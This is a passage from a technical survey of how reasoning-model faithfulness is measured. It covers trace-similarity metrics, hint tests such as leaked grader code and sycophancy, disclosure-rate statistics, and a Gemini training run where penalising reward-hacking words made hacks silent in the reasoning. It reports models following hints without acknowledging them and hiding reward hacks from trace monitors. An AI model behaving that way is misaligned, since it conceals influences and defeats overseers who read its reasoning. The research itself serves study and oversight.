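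Embeddings can also do badly on long traces. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) collected 45 traces, five for each of nine questions, and had people confirm that the five traces for each question were similar in meaning. When two embedding models were used to retrieve the similar traces, their top ten results contained 13.3% and 22.2% of them. Picking ten traces at random would find about as many as the better model did. The traces came from a system of several cooperating agents, so ordinary traces may be easier.

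Even an accurate similarity score can miss a change in the argument. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) compares the traces of several content-moderation agents. When the traces are highly similar but the conclusions differ, it interprets this as a sign that the agents raised overlapping considerations and applied them differently. A stricter method matches two steps only if each entails the other, given the question. This catches the change from 13 to 14 but treats the bottom row of the table as unchanged, even though that trace assumes the perimeter and works backwards to the hypotenuse.

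Catching the reversal requires a graph with claims as nodes and an arrow from each claim to the claims it supports. Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHEVAL*, have the model label each step with the earlier steps it depends on. Another model then splits the steps into single facts. To compare two graphs, they pair up the facts so that the total difference in meaning is as small as possible, pair the arrows separately, and add a fixed cost for anything left over. Dividing the total by the average size of the graphs gives nGED, a normalised graph edit distance. They combine it with $S_{\text{conc}}$, the similarity of the two conclusions:

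$$\text{distance} = 1 - \big[\beta\, S_{\text{conc}} + (1-\beta)\, e^{-\gamma\, \text{nGED}^2}\big]$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the conclusion and $\gamma$ sets how quickly structural differences lower the similarity. In one example, a laptop has 2% battery and a charger is within reach. Two traces that recommend plugging it in have an nGED of 0.18, a conclusion similarity of 0.98 and a distance of 0.10. Three other traces recommend dimming the screen, two of them because charging at 2% would supposedly damage the battery. The distances for these average 0.50.

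The arrows in this method don't have to connect matching claims, so the structural part could miss the reversed triangle argument, although the conclusion term would probably detect it. The graph also depends on the model's own labels. An ordinary trace has no labels, so another model has to infer the arrows and may get them wrong.

Repetition is also a problem, because a trace that checks a result twice would appear to contain an extra claim. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) merges restated steps before building its graphs, and 10.8% of its nodes had at least one restatement.

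### Why regenerated text nearly always counts as changed

In the six-outcome experiment, Lu and colleagues mark a trace as changed if any branch of the reasoning after the edit diverges from the original. The rule sets no minimum size for a divergence, so longer traces are more likely to count as changed. Even without an edit, a model continuing from the same point would reproduce a 1,000-token continuation exactly only about once in 23,000 attempts if it repeated each original token with probability 0.99.

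Comparing claims instead of tokens lowers the share of unedited reruns that count as changed, but not enough. If each of 30 later claims has an independent 95% chance of reappearing, at least one will be missing from 79% of unedited reruns. Thirty is a realistic number, since the Type I traces that led to hallucinations averaged 53 claims. When nearly every unedited rerun counts as changed, an edit can barely raise the rate.

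The rule also doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. It counts a trace as changed whether or not the trace soon returns to its original reasoning.

In practice, setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) to zero doesn't make reruns identical, though it should. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) compared ten runs of the same input at temperature zero and found the raw text much less stable than the answers extracted from it. According to *M-GATE* (2026), reasoning models are especially affected because an early divergence has a long trace in which to grow. DeepSeek's documentation states that temperature has no effect at all on its reasoning model. When *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sent that model the same prompt twice at temperature zero, the answers were identical but the derivations differed token by token.

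### Setting the threshold on unedited reruns

A rule for deciding whether a trace changed needs a threshold for how different two traces must be, and the natural way to set one is to measure how much traces differ without an edit. A researcher could choose a level of comparison, generate 20 unedited continuations from the point where the edit will go, and measure the distance between the traces in each of the 190 pairs. The threshold is the distance that only 5% of those pairs exceed. The researcher then generates edited continuations from the same point and compares each with an unedited one. If the edit did nothing, about 5% of these comparisons would exceed the threshold. If 41% do, the excess is 36 percentage points. Questions differ in how many routes lead to the answer, so each should have its own threshold where the budget allows.

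Borrowing a similarity threshold from another study is risky. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a step as redundant if its similarity to an earlier step exceeds 0.85. The study tried 21 thresholds and compared the resulting model rankings with rankings made by hand from 100 traces per dataset. The rankings agreed best at thresholds between 0.70 and 0.85. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but the result applies to single sentences and one embedding model. The summaries described above have an average similarity of 0.889, so a threshold of 0.85 would count a typical summary as the same trace.

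The comparison should cover only the text after the edit, because measuring the whole trace would make early edits look more powerful than late ones even if they weren't. Suppose a trace has 100 steps. An edit after step 90 that changes all ten remaining steps changes 10% of the whole trace, but 100% of the steps after the edit. An edit after step 10 that changes 18 of the 90 remaining steps changes 18% of the whole trace, but only 20% of the steps after the edit.

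The comparison should also leave out the inserted sentence, which always differs, and any line that states the answer. Otherwise, every changed answer produces a changed trace, and the researcher can no longer count how often one changes without the other. The conclusion term in Revalor and colleagues' distance creates this overlap. The term suits their purpose of measuring how much a model's reasoning varies, but someone studying edits should drop it.

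### Scoring whether the trace supports the answer

Trace-answer consistency can be measured from a single trace and the answer that follows it, without comparing them to an original. The simplest method is to have a person judge it, as Lu and colleagues did. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, can replace the human judge more cheaply.

Both kinds of scorer need a rule for abandoned ideas. A model may first calculate a perimeter as 32, then notice the mistake and settle on 30, so its trace contains sentences that contradict its answer. Comparing the answer only with the last conclusion stated in the trace avoids this problem, but can pass a trace whose steps don't support that conclusion. If the steps lead to 30 but the trace ends "so the perimeter is 31", an answer of 31 would pass.

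Another method is to show the trace to a second model without the question and ask for the answer. If the second model gives the same answer, the trace probably contained enough information to determine it. The researcher should first remove any line that states the answer, because the second model could simply copy it. The second model may also infer the question from the trace and answer from its own knowledge. For example, if a trace opens with "The user wants the capital of Australia", most models will answer "Canberra" even if the reasoning that follows is bad. The researcher can measure how often this happens by showing the second model only the opening of each trace.

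### Estimating sufficiency and completeness

Jia and colleagues use a similar idea to estimate sufficiency, their requirement that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the trace is known. A reference model $q$ reads the trace $C$ and assigns probabilities to the possible answers $A$. The measure is the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H_q(A \mid C) = -\sum_a q(a \mid C)\, \ln q(a \mid C)$$

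If the reference model assigns one answer a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13. If it assigns each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69. Lower entropy means a more sufficient trace. Jia and colleagues use a separate reference model so that the model that generated the trace isn't also used to evaluate it.

Entropy measures how certain the reference model is, not whether it agrees with the answer given. If the steps clearly lead to 30 but the original model answers 32, the reference model can be almost certain of 30. The entropy is then low even though the trace contradicts the answer. Researchers who use entropy to study consistency should also report how often the reference model's most likely answer matches the original model's answer.

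Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known. To estimate it, Jia and colleagues compare the model's answer probabilities $p$ in two conditions, one normal and one in which they block the answer tokens from attending to the prompt $P$:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\ \big\|\ p(A \mid C)\big)$$

Suppose a model given a hint assigns "32" a probability of 0.95 normally and 0.60 when the answer's direct access to the prompt is blocked, with the remaining probability on "30". The divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33, so the prompt still contributes something that the trace doesn't supply. A value near zero suggests that the trace is complete, but this test may make the text of the trace look more complete than it is. The model computed its internal representations of the trace with access to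 the prompt, and those can carry information that the written words don't.

The second estimate uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token's embedding. Jia and colleagues add up the sensitivities for the prompt, the trace and the answer, then report the prompt's share (Grad-DE, where lower is better) and the trace's share (Grad-Nec, their estimate of necessity, where higher is better). A trace may get a larger share simply by having more tokens, which matters when comparing models whose traces differ greatly in length.

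To validate the measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures both ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The divergence-based measure of necessity, which blocks the answer's attention to the trace rather than to the prompt, ranked the models in the wrong order. This is useful evidence against that measure but only weak evidence for the others, because a meaningless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

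A separate weakness of KL-DE is that, when a model is almost certain of its answer, small differences in that certainty can change the divergence sharply. Jia and colleagues saw this in a model trained to repair code, and they treat the gradients as their main measure.

### Why a consistent trace can be unfaithful

A model that answers 30 from memory can still write out a correct calculation. Any measure of consistency would give that trace a perfect score, even though the written steps did not affect the answer.

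If the trace instead gives the hypotenuse as 16 and the model still answers 30, the two are inconsistent, because the written steps lead to 33. Unless the model reached 30 by chance, it got the right number from something outside the text. This kind of inconsistency is evidence that the trace is unfaithful, whereas consistency is only weak evidence that a trace is faithful. A monitor that rewards consistency would also score a trace that rationalises a remembered answer above one that reveals a mismatch between the steps and the answer.

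*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* addresses this by comparing two kinds of dependence between steps. A step's semantic support is a minimal set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, the step follows. Its predictive dependence is how much the earlier steps affect the probability that the model writes it. For a whole trace, the paper divides the predictive dependence $D$ into two parts:

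$$D = D_{\text{outside support}} + D_{\text{from support}}, \qquad \text{unfaithful share} = \frac{D_{\text{outside support}}}{D}$$

In the triangle trace, the step "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" needs only the question and the earlier step that gives 13. The trace might also contain the aside "I think I've seen this one, and it was 30". If the aside makes the model more likely to write the sum, that influence counts as outside support. A reader who checks only whether the arithmetic supports the answer would miss this influence.

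Every probability in this calculation is conditional on the question, so the method doesn't detect the prompt's direct influence on the answer. If the prompt alone already leads a model to answer 30, its steps may depend very little on one another in either sense. Jia and colleagues' completeness measure targets this direct influence, but neither paper's measure covers both it and the dependence between steps.

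### Testing thinking drafts from within and at the answer

Xiong and colleagues measured the two links in this chain separately by editing the drafts of six open-weight reasoning models. Four models, with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other two, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B, received reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and an MMLU subset of 88 questions on global facts. Most results use drafts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote.

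For the test within the draft, Xiong and colleagues inserted a misleading step near the start, middle or end. Besides relabelling the options, they sometimes altered the option the draft had chosen so that it was no longer correct. A model passes if its conclusion fits its response to the step, whether it corrected the step or followed it.

The draft-to-answer test changes the draft's conclusion and measures two rates. *Draft reliance* is how often the model's immediate answer matches the one it gives after writing an explanation. *Draft-answer consistency* is how often the answer matches the altered conclusion. The table gives average percentages as GPQA / MMLU.

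| Model | Passes within the draft | Draft reliance | Draft-answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 46 / 57 | 49 / 80 | 40 / 78 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 46 / 49 | 68 / 78 | 44 / 57 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 55 / 65 | 71 / 93 | 46 / 65 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 58 / 68 | 67 / 95 | 41 / 82 |
| QwQ-32B | 58 / 66 | 84 / 86 | 20 / 13 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 56 / 68 | 67 / 78 | 30 / 50 |

Within the draft, larger models generally did better, and explicitly correcting a change led to the expected conclusion more often than following it did. Two failures show why the test must check both the text and the conclusion. In one, QwQ accepted a relabelled list in which 19% had become option C, then chose "B) 19%", using the old label. In the other, it explicitly rejected an altered list of options but still switched its choice from C to B. A measure based only on the continuation's wording would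 count this as a successful correction.

Xiong and colleagues compare each continuation with the original draft's conclusion, but they don't report a baseline in which the model continues the same draft without an inserted step. A 7-billion-parameter model that takes over DeepSeek-R1's draft might reach a different conclusion even without that step, so the step may not have caused all of the model's failures.

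The reported effect of phrasing may reflect a difference in claimed authority. The version of the misleading step written as a second thought begins with "Wait" but then announces that "a reliable external correction has just come in", while the plain version only rechecks the options. Models may have taken the second-thought version more seriously because of this claim, and not because it interrupts the reasoning.

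The name "draft reliance" is misleading. The rate measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without writing an explanation, so a model that ignored the draft and always answered from the question would score 100%. High reliance is evidence of dependence on the draft only when consistency is also high. On GPQA, QwQ has the highest reliance, at 84%, but the lowest consistency, at 20%, which means its answer is seldom the one the altered draft ends on.

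Low consistency isn't always a fault either. In half the tests, the altered conclusion only stated that another option was best, after a draft of reasoning that may have supported a different answer. A reader could reasonably judge that the draft as a whole still supported the original answer. In the other half, GPT-4o-mini wrote an argument for the new conclusion. When the models could write an explanation before answering GPQA questions, adding the argument raised the 32B distilled model's consistency from 17% to 43%, but QwQ's only from 17% to 21%. The lack of an argument therefore doesn't fully explain QwQ's low consistency.

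The 7B model behaved quite differently. Its answers to GPQA questions matched the bare statement 77% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but only 23% of the time when it wrote an explanation first. It seems to copy the last line when it has no room to reason, and to reconsider when it can reason first. Someone monitoring the model could see this extra reasoning in the explanation, but only if they read past the end of the draft.

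Skywork-OR1 offers a cleaner comparison because its developers trained it from the 32B distilled model. Its average consistency was 11 points lower than the distilled model's on GPQA and 32 points lower on MMLU. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think makes the model rely more on its own computation during the answer stage. OR1 also tended to repeat itself in its MMLU explanations, which averaged 6,623 tokens after the argued conclusions, against 14 for the distilled model. But repetition can't explain the whole difference. When both models had to answer immediately, without an explanation, the distilled model followed the argued conclusions on MMLU 92% of the time and OR1 60%.

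## Whether the trace admits what influenced the answer

A trace can support its answer at every step and still leave out the reason the model chose that answer. In the hint test, researchers check for such omissions by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, a person or another model checks whether the new trace acknowledges the hint.

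*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. In one version, the correct option in every worked example at the start of the prompt was (A). This pushed models towards (A) on the real question, but their traces gave other reasons. Later studies mostly use six hints from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who applied them to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The table shows how each hint would point to option (B).

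| Hint | How the prompt conveys it |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user suggests (B) and asks what the model thinks |
| Consistency | A scripted earlier reply, presented as the model's own, gives (B) |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in the worked examples and (B) in the real question |
| Metadata | Tags placed before the question list (B) as the answer |
| Grader hacking | Leaked checking code accepts only (B) |
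| Unethical information | A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to a system, and gives (B) |

Under a strict rule, a trace counts as acknowledging a hint only if it mentions the hint and relies on it. A trace that works out (B) independently and then notes that the user agrees would not count.

### Influence rate and disclosure rate

A question is eligible for the test only if the model's first answer differs from the hinted option, because a model that has already chosen (B) can't switch to it. The two rates are

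$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switch to the hinted option}}{\text{eligible questions}}$$

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{answers that switch to the hinted option}}$$

Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions with four options each, and the hint always points to a wrong option that the model didn't choose without it, so all 200 are eligible. The model switches to the hinted option on 20 of them, and 8 of those 20 traces acknowledge the hint. The influence rate is 10% and the disclosure rate is 40%.

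The study has 200 questions, but its 40% disclosure rate is based on only the 20 traces where the hint changed the answer. Reclassifying one trace would shift the rate by 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If the hint had changed 100 answers and 40 of their traces had acknowledged it, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be 31% to 50%. The disclosure rate is therefore harder to measure precisely for models that are better at ignoring hints.

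A disclosure rate can also mislead when reported without the influence rate. If one model switches its answer on 100 of the 200 questions and acknowledges the hint in 50 of those traces, while another switches on 10 and acknowledges it in 3, the first has the better disclosure rate, 50% against 30%. But it also has 50 influenced answers whose traces don't acknowledge the hint, while the second has 7. Someone choosing a model to deploy would probably care more about these counts than about the disclosure rates.

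### Correcting for switches that happen by chance

Some answers would have switched to the hinted option without the hint, because the model's answers vary from run to run. The hint didn't influence those answers, so counting their traces as failures to disclose its influence makes the disclosure rate too low. Chen and colleagues estimate how many such answers there are from the answers that switched to an option other than the hinted one, since the hint can't easily explain those switches.

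Let $p$ be the share of eligible questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, $q$ the share on which it switches to a different unhinted option, and $n$ the number of options. There are $n-2$ unhinted options that it could switch to. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any option, the hinted option should receive $q/(n-2)$ of them. The share of switches to the hinted option that the hint caused is then

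$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}, \qquad \text{corrected disclosure rate} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{raw rate}}{\alpha},\ 1\right)$$

In the example, $p$ is 20/200, or 0.10. Suppose the model also switched to an unhinted option on 12 questions, so $q$ is 0.06. Each of the two unhinted options received about 6 chance switches, so the hinted option probably did too. This gives $\alpha = 1 - 0.06/(2 \times 0.10) = 0.7$. The corrected disclosure rate is 0.40/0.7, or 57%, the same as dividing the 8 acknowledgements by 14 switches instead of 20.

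The correction removes a bias but adds noise, because it relies on another small count. If 18 answers had switched to unhinted options instead of 12, the corrected rate would be 73%. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, the hint moved no more answers than chance would have, and there is no disclosure rate to report.

The assumption that chance switches spread evenly is reasonable when the hint points to a wrong option, but it fails when the hint is correct. The eligible questions are then those the model first got wrong, and a model that retries such a question is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. For example, a model given the hint on 40 such questions might switch to the correct option on 20 and to another wrong option on 4, with 8 of the 20 traces acknowledging the hint. The formula attributes only 2 of the 20 switches to chance and gives a corrected rate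 of 8 out of 18, or 44%. If the model would have got 10 of the 20 right just by trying again, the rate should be 8 out of 10, or 80%. Running the unhinted question several times, and dropping it if the model ever reaches the hinted answer, avoids most of this problem.

### Disclosure rates across models

Chen and colleagues reported disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether other models have similarly low rates by giving the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. It used 300 questions from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs.

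The models' disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, although the choice of classifier can change the overall rate on the same cases by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young finds that a model's family and training method predict its disclosure rate better than its size does. That may be so, but with only 12 models in nine families, it is hard to separate a family's effect from an individual model's.

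Disclosure rates also vary by type of hint. They were lowest for consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%), although Young had expected them to be lowest for metadata and grader hints. In Chen and colleagues' version of the consistency hint, the user tells the model not to anchor on its previous response. A model that acknowledged that response's influence would therefore be reporting that it had ignored an instruction, which may be one reason for the low rate.

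The result depends even more on whether the scorer reads the reasoning trace or the final response. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in the trace in about 87.5% of influenced cases, but in the response in only about 28.6%. Young suggests that models recognise the influence internally and suppress it in what they tell the user. But the response is usually shorter and leaves out most of the reasoning, so some of the gap may be ordinary summarising. Either way, a user who sees only the response would miss most of the acknowledgements.

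A 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment covered thirty models. Anthropic had written in the system cards (reports published alongside its models) for several recent Claude models that they no longer used hints often enough for the test to be informative. In the replication, every Claude model still followed hints, though the newer ones did so less often than those Chen and colleagues had tested. Claude Fable 5 followed incorrect hints more than any other Claude model in the replication. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leaked grader code was by far the most effective incorrect hint, while a user's suggestion had almost no effect.

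Models followed incorrect hints less often than correct ones, but disclosed the incorrect hints they followed more often. This difference in disclosure appeared in all thirty models, with a median of about 34 percentage points. Part of it came from the scoring rule, which counted a hint as disclosed only if the trace relied on it. A model given a correct hint can often find a valid argument for the answer, so even when the trace mentions the hint, it's unclear whether the trace relies on it. Counting any mention as disclosure reduced the median difference to about 21 points.

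Another part of the gap came from models that solved the problem on a second attempt. The researchers ran each initially wrong question five times without a hint and dropped any that the model got right at least once, which removed about 41% of the questions. The median gap fell to 19 points but never disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model led to a wrong option has no sound derivation to write down, so it may have little to cite besides the hint.

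Young cites a more extreme asymmetry from earlier work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

The results for correct hints come from small samples because capable models get few of the questions wrong. Most models had 14 to 63 eligible questions from MMLU and 11 to 83 from GPQA, so differences between individual models mean little. For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only a summary of the trace, which may omit a mention of the hint that was in the full trace. They also failed to reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. In their tests, the model followed incorrect hints far less often and disclosed them more often.

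### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of traces did not mention it, whatever the model, task or type of hint. They dispute what this means. In their view, any trace has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have contributed to the answer.

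To test this, they applied two other measures to the traces that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful. The filler test, which replaces the trace with an ellipsis, classified more than 20% of the flagged traces as faithful in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-square hint. With two larger models, it classified up to 72% as faithful. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that the unlearning test could assess counted as faithful on every task and with every hint.

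These percentages can't be added together, because the unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, and the filler test would generally count those traces as unfaithful. The unlearning figures are also probably too high, because many answers changed when Mitsuhashi and colleagues had a model unlearn an unrelated sentence.

More importantly, both measures test whether the trace affected the answer, while the hint test checks whether the trace reports the hint. A model given a hint could invent a persuasive argument for the hinted option, and that argument could then determine its answer. The trace would count as faithful under the filler test, even though a reader couldn't tell from it that the hint mattered.

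Zaman and Srivastava also looked for the hint in the model's intermediate activations, using the logit lens, a method that translates activations into the tokens they most resemble. Even when a trace never used words such as "Stanford" or "professor", those words sometimes surfaced in the activations, often near the word "answer", at turns such as "however" and at the start of numbered steps. This fits their view that the hint shapes the reasoning without appearing in it. But the same result would be expected if the trace concealed the hint, so it does little to distinguish the two interpretations.

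### Sampling more traces with faithful@k

If a trace omits the hint only because it is selective, other traces for the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore ask how likely it is that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. They generate 128 traces for each hinted question and keep the $n$ whose answer is the hinted option. If $c$ of those mention the hint, then, averaging over questions,

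$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\,\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that none of the $k$ traces mentions the hint. The analysis excludes questions where $n$ is smaller than the largest $k$ used.

When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, faithful@16 reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With the metadata and black-square hints, drawing more traces made almost no difference for any of these three models. The larger Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with more traces on all three hints, most of all on the professor hint.

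An example shows how fast the measure can grow. Suppose 40 traces for a question end in the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the hint. The disclosure rate is 10%, but

$$\text{faithful@}16 = 1 - \frac{24 \times 23 \times 22 \times 21}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37} \approx 0.88$$

Both figures describe the same model behaviour. A user has a 10% chance of learning about the hint from reading one trace and an 88% chance from reading sixteen.

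Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the complaint that the measure cherry-picks favourable traces. They reply that a steady rise with $k$ fits incomplete reporting better than random disclosure, and that random disclosure would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. Neither point is convincing. The measure can never fall as $k$ increases, whatever causes the disclosures. Random disclosure can also produce a steep curve for one hint and a nearly flat curve for another. If a model mentioned the professor at random in 10% of traces and the metadata in 0.1%, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen traces would be about 81% for the professor and 1.6% for the metadata.

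Their abstract also suggests that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, but faithful@k gives the model more attempts without raising the token limit on each one. It does show that some models can mention a professor's hint but usually don't, and that the same models almost never mention a hint in the metadata. In their separate mediation results, traces that never mentioned the professor still carried part of the hint's effect, which is better evidence that a trace can influence the answer without mentioning the hint.

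### Why the omission still matters

The hint test has an advantage over most measures of faithfulness because the researcher knows one thing that influenced the answer. If a model switches to (B) after reading leaked grader code, and its trace contains only a chemistry argument for (B), the researcher can see the omission without reconstructing the model's whole computation. Any single switch could be an accident, but after correction for chance, switches across a set of questions are good evidence that the hint influenced the answers.

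Zaman and Srivastava accept a version of this. They say the test measures whether a model reports a known intervention that changed its answer, which they consider useful but not a measure of faithfulness. Reporting may be what matters to someone who monitors a model by reading its traces. If a trace omits the leaked code, that reader can't learn from it that the code influenced the answer, even if every reason the trace gives is real.

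The length of the traces also makes compression a less satisfying explanation. Young notes that Chen and colleagues found that traces leaving out the hint were longer than those mentioning it, the opposite of what one would expect if models lacked room for it. Selectivity could still be the cause, since a model may have learned to leave out such influences however much it writes, but that would give a reader just as much reason to worry.

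The objection applies more strongly to using the disclosure rate as a target. A trace can mention a hint that had no effect, and a model trained to mention hints might learn to do so without describing the rest of its reasoning any better. Zaman and Srivastava warn against optimising for the disclosure rate and recommend training models to reveal influences that arise in real use.

### When training changes the trace more than the behaviour

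Training can also lead a model to act in ways that its trace doesn't show. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That training rewarded the answers, whereas a training signal at Google acted on the trace itself.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, which earn the reward for a training task without doing the task as intended. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The three figures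 have different denominators:

| What Google measured | Compared with | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Their frequency at the start | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Their level at the start | Up 26% |
| Hacks that the reasoning never mentions | All reward hacks at that stage | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is the fall in how often certain terms appeared, not in the number of hacks that the model discussed openly. The share of hacks with some mention in the reasoning fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative fall of only 28%. The number of openly discussed hacks could have fallen by 61% only if the total number of hacks had dropped by almost half, and the solutions suggest that it rose. The model may have continued to mention many of its hacks in fewer or milder words.

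If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the features are only a proxy for hacking. But a developer who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have concluded that the penalty was working, even though the solutions showed more signs of hacking than before.

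Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that pressure on the written reasoning, rather than continued training alone, caused the decline in the first run. However, one small run of each kind is little basis for estimating how large the effect would be in another model.

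## Hallucination rates and the spread or correction of errors

An intervention can also make a model state more falsehoods or fewer, and papers usually report this as a change in its hallucination rate. At least three quantities go by that name. Suppose a model gets 100 factual questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all questions, 25% of the questions it attempted and 50% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. With $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong answers and $D$ refusals, the three rates are

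$$\frac{W}{C+W+D} \qquad\quad \frac{W}{C+W} \qquad\quad \frac{W}{W+D}$$

Dividing the number of false answers by the number of all questions measures how often a user gets a false answer. Dividing it by the number of attempted answers measures how far to trust an answer the model gives. Dividing it by the number of questions not answered correctly measures how the model behaves when it lacks the right answer, and the result depends little on how many questions the model can answer correctly.

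The choice of rate can change the verdict on an intervention. In this invented example, each intervention affects ten of the model's responses:

| Effect of the intervention | Right / wrong / declined | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 20 / 20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Ten errors become right answers | 70 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |
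| Ten errors become refusals | 60 / 10 / 30 | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| Ten refusals become attempts, half of them right | 65 / 25 / 10 | 25% | 28% | 71% |

In the last column, replacing ten errors with refusals gives a better score than correcting them, because corrected answers drop out of the denominator. The bottom row looks worst on every rate, even though the user now sees five more correct answers.

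### Published rates with different denominators

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures factual recall with a benchmark that doesn't penalise refusals, because, as *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues, most benchmarks reward guessing. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A small model that knows little can still do well on this measure if it declines to answer most of the questions it doesn't know.

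Of the models listed, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right (rounding could move the 57% by a few points).

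According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark has 3,000 questions, and the firm's overall index includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components. Separating them makes sense because the hallucination rate is a poor measure of how much a model knows. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so a lower score than on the original version doesn't mean that a model got worse.

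OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* instead calculates the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. It gives results for two older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the last two columns below are calculated from those results.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
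| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The models rank the same on all three rates, but the gap between them is 49 percentage points when the rate is computed over all questions, 22 over attempted questions, and 65 over questions not answered correctly. Reporting the three counts is safest because readers can then compute any of the rates.

### Reasoning effort as an intervention

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Changing it is an intervention on the trace because the question and the model's parameters stay the same, but it is imprecise, since it changes all the text at once.

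Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without access to outside sources. For some models, they changed an effort setting or a budget of thinking tokens. For the rest, they made a small edit to the trace, appending "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They calculated the hallucination ratio over all questions.

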